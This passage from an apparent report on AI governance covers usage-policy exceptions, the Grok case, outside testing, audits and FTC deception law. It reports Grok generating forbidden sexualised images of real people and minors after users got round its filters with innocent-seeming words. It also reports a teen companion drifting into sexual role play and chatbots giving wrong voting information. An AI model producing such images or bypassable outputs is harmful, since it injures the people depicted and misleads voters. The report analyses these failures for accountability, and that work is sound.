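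Reviewing applications also gave developers a decision they could rely on. In the forum thread, one developer asked whether the change meant OpenAI now allowed apps that use customers' own API keys. Another replied that earlier discussions hadn't settled the question.

Monitoring was the practical choice for ordinary apps because OpenAI was about to have far more customers than it could interview. Monitoring works less well for high-risk uses, where compliance often depends on what happens outside the conversation.

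### Why missing human review is hard to detect

The tenant-screening app's traffic to the model looks the same whether or not the landlord reviews the ranking. Even a detector that found every app that ranks tenants couldn't identify the ones whose customers skip the review.

An AI agent's records can sometimes show that nobody reviewed its decisions. If the agent ranks the applicants and emails the rejections two seconds later, nobody has reviewed the ranking. But the operator can have its own software send the emails, so that the agent's records no longer show when they went out. The operator can also write "a person will check this" in its instructions to the model, whether or not anyone does.

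OpenAI's business terms have left human review to the customer, which doesn't help OpenAI find out whether it took place.

To find out whether a person actually reviews the AI's recommendations, the developer has to ask the operator for evidence. It could pick 50 recommendations at random and request the reviewer's name, the time spent and the final decision for each. It could also submit invented applications with deliberate mistakes and see whether anyone objects. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy provides for such checks. Checking every operator would be expensive, but the developer could start with those that make the most high-risk recommendations, which its monitoring can identify.

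### Exceptions for approved customers

Some customers are allowed to do things that the filters or even the published rules would normally stop. A security engineer looking for weaknesses in her employer's network asks similar questions to a criminal, so a filter that can't tell them apart blocks both. Anthropic lets eligible customers apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. The engineer would need only a change to the filter, because Anthropic's policy already allows security research authorised by the system's owner.

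OpenAI can also waive some of the rules for a partner. It considers who the partner is, what the partner wants to do, and which safeguards and commitments the partner offers. The waiver covers only that partner and use, on the conditions OpenAI sets.

Governments can get special terms too. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how states use AI, and that democracies shouldn't lack tools their adversaries have. The company still rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight.

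The objection is that exceptions make the public text unreliable. Anthropic's policy forbids predictive policing, for example, but readers can't tell from it whether a government contract relaxes that ban for their local police. OpenAI publicly requires human review for high-stakes actions, but its principles set a looser standard for the use of force. OpenAI writes that appropriate human judgement there "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People can instead set the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance.

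OpenAI compares its decisions on these partnerships to case law. Courts generally publish their judgments, but OpenAI plans to share its precedents "with the company". It also accepts that its view of some sensitive uses may be limited, which makes oversight by government watchdogs more important.

Exceptions are still better than banning useful work or leaving a rule so vague that anyone can claim to follow it. A company could answer most of the objection by keeping a public register of the rules it has relaxed, with the type of customer, reason, safeguards and end date for each exception. For secret work, it could at least publish the number of exceptions to each rule.

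### How Grok came to undress strangers

Grok made images that its developer's own rules forbade. SpaceXSI, then called xAI, had already banned pornographic depictions of people and the sexualisation of children in its January 2025 policy.

Over the following year, xAI made Grok much better at altering photographs. In March 2025, users of the social network X became able to ask the @Grok account to generate images, and about a month later they could ask it to edit them. A new model in July kept faces closer to the original photo. According to Duong (2026), in *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, the model included a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content. On 23 and 24 December, xAI rolled out an "Edit Image" button for pictures on X, including other people's.

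Within days, users were having Grok undress women and children. The companies later blamed "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards by using innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". The companies began investigating on 28 December, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the most detailed official account of the case. PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.

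The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Another estimate was 1.8 million. Both totals are far above Davidson and colleagues' minimum of 20,000. The commissioner took no position on the exact number.

### The limits of a rule for users

X first responded in early January by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In mid-January, it announced technical measures to stop Grok editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but only where this was illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of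 adults and children (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

The published rules also changed. The table compares the January 2025 policy with SpaceXSI's policy of August 2026, though some of the new wording may have first appeared in a version between them.

| | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images of real people | No pornographic depictions; no violating privacy | Also no "undressing or nudifying", or altering someone's image to show them in an intimate or sexual context |
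| Children | No sexualisation or exploitation | The same |
| Sanction stated in the policy | Action against the account, up to suspension or termination | The same |
| Whom the ban binds | The user | The user |

The new wording closes a gap. A user could argue that a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini wasn't pornographic, but he would find it much harder to argue that he hadn't undressed her. However, if he asks for the picture and Grok makes it, only he has broken the policy. SpaceXSI can close his account, but by then he may have shared the picture with thousands of people.

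The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected the companies' argument that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The commissioner's view is the better one. A developer can't see whether a landlord reviews a ranking, but Grok's maker has the original photo, the request and the finished image before anyone else sees the result, so it can refuse to deliver the image.

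Forbidden images on this scale are hard to explain as the work of a few clever attackers, although users did look for ways round the safeguards and no filter will stop them all. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analysed over 20,000 of Grok's images from the week after Christmas and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing, though some of these pictures were probably harmless. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen to about 10%. X was restricting the feature around that time, but the public outcry may also have put users off.

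A useful policy would therefore make a promise about the product, such as that Grok won't make sexual images from photos of real people, and the company would publish how often Grok breaks that promise in tests. xAI couldn't report this. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, but xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to count such images on the separate Grok app. xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

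The later safeguards didn't fully solve the problem. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### What regulators have done about Grok

The Canadian commissioner ruled on 11 June 2026 that both companies had broken privacy law. He recommended that X suspend the Grok function until it had comprehensive safeguards, but he can't force the companies to comply (JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026)). They disputed his findings but promised further protections. He acknowledged their new safeguards but left the case unresolved because the companies hadn't shown that the safeguards worked.

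Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and then announced tests of Grok on X, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) contains no finding on those duties yet, but Ofcom promises another update by the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

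The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by 3 December. Large platforms in the EU must assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that X hadn't mentioned Grok as a potential risk in any of its three annual reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the week of 3 December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators haven't vigorously enforced the existing ones.

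In the United States, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexualised images of minors, and Arizona opened an investigation (Branch, in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, alleging that it misled consumers about its safeguards. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got round the protections and that the company had since tightened them.

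Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Because this claim concerns how the company built and released the product, a policy that tells users not to misuse it may offer little defence. The courts haven't ruled on either case.

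## Checking a company's promises from outside

Even Canada's privacy commissioner couldn't find out how many forbidden images the Grok app had made, because xAI had no reliable way to count them. Researchers, journalists and customers have less access than a regulator, but they can still check some promises with only the published policy or an ordinary account. To check others, they need the company's help.

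| Method | What the checker needs | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing policy versions | Saved copies of the policy | What the company promised on a given date, and whether it later weakened the promise | Whether the company kept the promise |
| Scoring public documents | Everything the company has published | Whether the company has offered evidence | Whether the evidence is true, or what the company did without publishing it |
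| Testing as a customer | An account | That the product does something the company ruled out | Why it happens, or how often it happens to all customers |
| Testing with the company's consent | Permission, and often special access | Weaknesses in unreleased versions or behind the filters | Whether staff follow the company's procedures |
| Auditing from inside | Records, systems and staff | Whether people did the tests and reviews the company describes | Harms that nobody looked for or recorded |

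Suppose the maker of the household assistant promises that the assistant asks before paying and that an outside firm tested it for 200 hours. A customer can check the first promise by sending herself an invoice and seeing whether the assistant asks before paying it. Checking the 200 hours requires access to the firm's timesheets and a record of the version it tested.

### Comparing versions of a policy

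OpenAI makes comparison fairly easy by linking to the previous version of its usage policies and keeping a changelog, but reading the changelog doesn't replace reading both texts. In the entry for 21 October 2026, OpenAI describes its new wording on high-stakes uses as a clarification, although replacing "decisions" with "actions" extended the wording to much of what AI agents do.

Software can watch a company's policies for changes, but it raises some false alarms, so someone still has to read each change it flags. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists two modified sentences in OpenAI's usage policies on 26 July, but the texts before and after were identical. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for that month either.

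A comparison can also show that a company has backed away from a promise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that rewrites a promise before acting against it hasn't broken the new version, so it helps to keep a dated copy of the old one.

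### How 16 companies scored on the 2023 commitments

The 2023 White House pledges did not provide for anyone to check whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies that signed had done so.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had reported its safety evaluations, which gave them 480 judgements to make. A company got a point if its own public documents, gathered up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

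Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. All four authors settled the rest by discussion. The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people who each gave out half the points at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the pledges' vague wording. Scorers could disagree, for example, about how much a company has to do before it is "protecting children".

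The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and records of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on harm to society | 4 | 55% |
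| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team tests | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The paper has two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores 0% in the introduction and 100% in the detailed results. Protecting model weights ranks last either way, but with only 16 companies, one disputed score can move an average by six points.

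The 92% score for watermarks overstates how well the companies did, because half of them got full marks only because they made no models that produce sound or images.

The details on testing are more useful for judging a responsible AI policy. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-team tests covered every kind of risk in the pledge. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise what a model can do but much less reason to publish how it fails.

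A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies had never agreed to publish what they did. A company with excellent security would have scored zero if it kept its methods private, even though publishing details of how it guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

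A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that undermined it.

The scoring was stricter than some companies' own assessments. Salesforce, for instance, counted its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, towards the pledge. It got no point because it hadn't specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

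Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what would count as evidence, fit each company's business, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. They suggest that other companies publish a web page like Anthropic's, which lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such a page saves outsiders a long search, though they still have to decide whether the actions are enough.

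### Newer scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had experts grade nine companies in July 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The letter grades hide some of the differences. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. On the usual American scale, a B- starts at 2.7, a C+ at 2.3 and a C at 2.0, so Anthropic and OpenAI just missed a higher grade and Google DeepMind barely earned a C.

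The overall grade is also a poor guide to a consumer product. Only nine of the index's 37 indicators concern current harms, and the best grade in that area was a B-. Four others cover "existential safety", where no company scored above a D+. A parent deciding whether a chatbot is suitable for her son learns little from a grade that combines the two. eWeek points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

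The 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index inspired Wang and colleagues' method. The index uses 100 indicators to score companies on how openly they describe how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the 2025 edition had new questions and companies. Because the index measures openness, a company that fully describes a dangerous product could still score well.

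The MIT AI Agent Index describes individual products instead of grading companies. Its entry on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent notes that the user must approve some actions and can stop the agent at any time. The only outside testing it lists is SecureBio's work on biological risks, which doesn't help a customer worried about unwanted purchases. The entry marks compliance with existing standards as "unsure" and known incidents as "None found". Like a zero in Wang and colleagues' study, the latter means only that a search found no incidents, and some may still have occurred.

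### Common Sense Media's test of Grok

An outsider with an account can check what a product does without relying on the company's documents. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 and rated its risk "Unacceptable".

According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17. They used Grok's iPhone app, its website and the @grok account on X, on free and paid plans. They tried text, voice, images, video and "companions" (AI characters with their own personalities), and repeated the tests with Kids Mode on and off.

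xAI's terms required users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. The website didn't check anyone's age, and the app accepted whatever age the user typed. Even in Kids Mode, Grok used sexually violent language and explained dangerous ideas in detail. In long conversations Good Rudi, a red panda companion meant for teenagers, began replying in the voices of the adult companions and allowed sexual role play.

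In mid-January, X announced restrictions on undressing people in images. The testers checked these too and still found it "relatively easy" to get revealing fake images with a free account. An outside test can contradict a company's announcement within days, while the official investigations of Grok took months.

These tests are strong evidence that the failures existed. The testers avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know, so an ordinary user could have run into the same problems. But "relatively easy" isn't a failure rate, so nobody could use it to tell whether Grok had improved by the summer. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it may have missed some harmful responses and that its findings describe Grok as it was in mid-January.

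### Two tests of voting information

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test. The firm Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products to common voter questions about 63 closely fought races. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

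In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the app. The nonprofit answered that it had gotten similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

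Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. A developer interface can lack the web search, warnings and instructions that the app has, and collecting 150,000 answers doesn't correct for testing the wrong interface. If the nonprofit put the same questions to the web version, its reply largely meets the objection. The developer results also matter because a firm that built a voting guide on Claude would have started from that version. Testers can avoid this dispute by publishing separate results for each interface.

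The other test, reported in ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), covered general questions in English. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, judged that 12% of the answers could seriously mislead a voter, which is close to the nonprofit's 14%. It found 29% incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, about twice the nonprofit's rate, but more than half of those were only incomplete or unclear. One chatbot, Muse Spark, twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.

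In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), popular chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. But a chatbot that recognises a well-known false story may still not know that a county has moved its polling station.

Whether a wrong answer breaks a promise depends on what the company promised. OpenAI's business terms have made customers responsible for judging whether an answer is accurate, so a wrong polling date could be a serious product fault without breaching the contract. An outside tester should therefore choose a specific sentence in the policy and design a test to show whether it is true.

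### Rules against testing

Testing a product without permission may break the company's rules. OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Its terms of use also forbid bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations".

The usage policies do allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" but don't explain how this differs from safety testing. A researcher might ask ChatGPT to rank ten invented rental applicants to see whether it refuses. Even if she considers this an evaluation, OpenAI could call it an unsolicited safety test and close her account.

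Other companies have tied the need for permission more closely to bypassing safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibited bypassing them to produce harmful output without its authorisation. In January 2025, xAI made exceptions only for members of an official red team and people with its permission. On a plain reading, both rules allow people to ask ordinary questions and record the answers, which is an advantage over OpenAI's wording.

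Even an unenforced ban can discourage research. Shayne Longpre and others argued in a 2024 study, cited by Wang and colleagues, that fear of legal action suppresses outside reports of weaknesses. Half of the 16 companies that signed the White House pledges scored zero on rewarding such reports.

Longpre and other researchers have proposed a safe harbour, a company's promise to protect people who test its AI in good faith. The company would commit not to sue these testers and would also protect their accounts, because losing access can keep them from finishing their work even if they are never sued.

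Companies have good reasons for some limits on outside testing. A company often can't tell a researcher's messages from a criminal's, and anyone caught misusing a product could claim to be testing it. A published trick can also spread to thousands of people before the company has fixed the weakness. Some tests would be illegal even with the company's permission. In many countries, for example, producing sexual images of children is a crime even for someone who wants to show that a chatbot will make them.

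None of this requires a general ban on unapproved testing. A company can keep its filters on for everyone and still agree not to punish researchers who get past them:

> We will not sue anyone, or close their account, for testing our products in good faith. Testers must use their own accounts and invented people, avoid other customers' data, and stop once they have enough evidence of a failure. They must tell us about a dangerous weakness 30 days before publishing it, but they do not need our approval to publish. If we suspend a tester by mistake, someone outside the company will decide the appeal within ten days. This promise does not cover acts that are crimes whatever their purpose.

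The requirement to stop would exclude a man who sends his former partner 40 threats and claims it is research. The 30-day and ten-day periods are placeholders. The 30 days should apply only to weaknesses that publication would make more dangerous. They shouldn't apply to a wrong polling date, because publishing the error wouldn't make it more dangerous, and a month would be too long to wait if the election were a week away.

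Researchers who need more than an ordinary account have to get the company's consent. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Apollo needed Anthropic's cooperation to test its approval checker. Such access allows deeper testing, but the company chooses who gets it and can usually influence what those researchers publish. Tests by ordinary customers are a useful check on that influence.

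### The White House accord

Some promises concern what happens inside the company, such as who reviewed the test results before a launch. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is supposed to open this work to outside auditors. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 pledges but not the accord.

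Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
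3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met administration officials on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* report the dates in the White House's statement.

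| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The agreement is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Semafor wrote that the deadlines add "heft", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines also make it easy to spot a company without an auditor, since anyone can ask on 1 January who its auditor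 is.

However, audits have no completion deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report three years later and still have met every deadline. The board committee is also due to meet only a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so it may well review compliance before the auditor has found anything.

The audit standard is weak too. Auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A companion chatbot designed to keep teenagers talking for as long as possible could pass that test. The risks the accord names are also mostly severe ones, such as hacking and biological weapons. An auditor who checked only for those would have no reason to examine how a chatbot handles rental applications or responds to a suicidal user.

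The accord improves on the 2023 pledges by having someone outside the company do the checking. It doesn't meet Wang and colleagues' main recommendation, because none of the four commitments requires a public report.

### What an auditor needs to see

To check a promise about testing, an auditor has to see records from the time of the tests, because a summary prepared for the audit could leave out a failed test that led to a rerun. For the household assistant, these records would include dated pass marks, all test results and waivers, and proof that the version tested was the version released. The auditor should also talk to staff without their managers present.

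The auditor, not the company, should choose which releases to examine. Suppose a company made 40 releases in a year and skipped a required test for four of them. An auditor who examines five at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. She would have to examine 20 to have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the company chooses the releases, she may never find any.

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this conflict of interest in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported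 more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few firms can audit an advanced AI model, and some already work for the companies. Rechecking a sample of each auditor's work would still be possible.

Under the accord, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, which can order changes. But a private report can't reassure the 73% of respondents in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll who worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. A company could publish the auditor's name and fee, the promises and releases examined, the records it refused to hand over, and the auditor's conclusion on each promise. It could hold back details that would help an attacker, as long as the auditor confirms that the omissions don't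 change the conclusions.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can already hire an outside body to certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The certifier checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year, so the checks follow a regular timetable, which the accord lacks.

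The standard covers how the company manages its work but sets no maximum failure rate for its products. A certifier could confirm that the maker of the household assistant has a procedure for testing payments, follows it and records the results. The assistant could still pay one fake invoice in 50 if the company had decided to accept that risk.

The company also pays the certifier and usually publishes the certificate without the full audit report. Customers can check whether the certificate covers the product they use, since it may apply to only one part of the business. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has a working process for keeping its promises, but a customer would learn more about whether the assistant asks before paying by sending it a fake invoice.

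## When a broken promise becomes a legal matter

A customer who catches the household assistant paying a fake invoice has good evidence that its maker broke a promise. Whether the maker also broke the law depends largely on how it worded the promise. In the United States, the main law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, so they must rely on other laws, mostly state laws.

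### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably. The statement, omission or action must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company misled anyone.

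If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If a sentence has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline. The FTC usually ignores obvious exaggeration and honest opinion, but it presumes that express claims are material.

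The table applies the test to three sentences. The first two come from a chatbot maker and the third from an insurer that uses AI to assess claims.

| Sentence | Could it mislead a reasonable consumer? | Is it material? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We care about safety" | Rarely, since it states no fact that anyone could check | Doubtful | No case on this sentence alone |
| "We red-team every release" | Yes, if the company skipped a release or barely tested it | Presumed, but the company could dispute it | A possible case |
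| "A human reviews every claim" | Yes, if the system refuses some claims alone | Almost certainly, since people's money depends on it | A strong case |

The first sentence could still get the company into legal trouble if internal messages showed that its leaders didn't believe it, because the FTC can act against opinions that aren't honestly held.

In the second, "every" is the easiest word to disprove. "Red-team" is harder to disprove because it is loosely defined. The company could argue that even a brief test counts, and the FTC could reply that customers would expect a serious search for failures. The company might have a stronger argument that the sentence wasn't material, because a line deep in a system card probably influences fewer buyers than the same line in an app store.

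The insurer's own records would show whether anyone had opened each file. If one reviewer handles 400 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, the sentence is literally true but may still mislead customers about the kind of review they get. The insurer can also become liable later if it stops the reviews to save money but leaves the sentence on its website, because the sentence is no longer true.

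### Four FTC cases about AI claims

The FTC's closest cases all ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations at a trial.

| Company and product | Claim | What the FTC alleged | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, a legal chatbot | It works like a human lawyer | The company never tested this | Pay $193,000, notify subscribers, and have evidence for any such claim |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | It has no gender or racial bias | The company lacked the evidence | Have competent and reliable testing behind claims about accuracy or bias |
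| Evolv, a weapons scanner | It detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | It missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops and water bottles | Let some schools cancel their contracts, and don't misrepresent the product or its testing |
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | It is 98% accurate | The figure came from tests on a different kind of text | Have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well it works |

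DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, the company had no lawyers check the quality of the service's legal work. Its website also attributed praise to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece. The FTC's final order required DoNotPay to pay the equivalent of about 5,400 two-month subscriptions.

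In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive told the State Bar of California that the company would stop using the "robot lawyer" slogan, but the company kept using it. The FTC described this broken promise in its complaint, but based both of its charges on what DoNotPay had told consumers about the service's abilities.

Workado advertised its AI detector as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint* gives lower figures for the underlying model on a mix of non-academic human and AI text. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised 53.2% of the AI-written text. If both figures come from one test with equal amounts of each kind, the model classified about 96% of the human text correctly. It was therefore far worse than advertised but better than the "coin toss" in the FTC's announcement, because a coin would also flag half of the human text. Accounts of the case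 often give the detector's overall accuracy as 53%, as the announcement did, but that figure covers only the AI-written text.

Workado took its figure from the students who built the model. They had tested it on research abstracts, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The maker of the household assistant would make the same mistake if it advertised a developer's score for the model alone as the failure rate of the finished product.

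Evolv's case shows that people's safety can depend on a company's claims about accuracy. Its scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The FTC says that when the school made the scanner more sensitive, half of its alarms were false. The order forbids Evolv from misrepresenting "testing, or the results of any testing". It binds only Evolv, but a chatbot company under a similar order would violate it by claiming to have run a red-team test that never took place.

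No decided FTC case has yet rested specifically on a broken responsible AI promise, such as a promise to test a model before release or to have a person review its decisions. These four cases concern claims about what the product could do. IntelliVision comes close because its claim was about freedom from bias, a common theme of AI principles, but the FTC treated it as a claim about performance.

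Broken privacy promises are a good guide to how such a case might go. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts but kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the pictures and the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. The same approach could easily extend to a promise like "a person will review your claim". It would be harder to apply to "we red-team every release", because a court would first have to decide what customers understood by it.

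### The FTC's narrower course

In July 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The 2024 order had banned Rytr from offering a service that writes customer reviews.

The FTC originally argued that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive people, and that the service was unfair because it could produce convincing reviews in bulk. Neither argument depended on anything Rytr had promised. In *In the Matter of Rytr LLC, Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the complaint hadn't shown a violation. The complaint hadn't alleged that anyone published a false review, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers were using the tool to deceive. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a genuine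 review.

The FTC still acts against false claims about what AI can do. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes several recent cases. In one, three companies advertised a service that they said chose adverts by listening to people's conversations through their devices. The service actually resold email lists, and the companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000. Another case ended in an $18 million judgment against Air AI over promises of business earnings and refunds.

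On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a further use of deception law. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive users if it steers its AI's answers away from what they reasonably expect without telling them. Ordinary model errors generally wouldn't count. A company could avoid liability by disclosing the steering prominently, but a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough (Inside Privacy, 2026).

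Suppose the tenant-screening firm stops its app from marking down applicants from poor neighbourhoods, because the practice had been shutting out many Black applicants. If landlords expected a plain prediction of who would pay the rent, the FTC might see the change as undisclosed steering of the results. Without the change, the firm might face a discrimination claim. The safest course would be to make the change and tell landlords about it on the screen that shows the ranking.

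On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). It hasn't said what conduct it is examining. If it asks for records of safety tests, it could compare them with what the companies told the public.

### For and against this course

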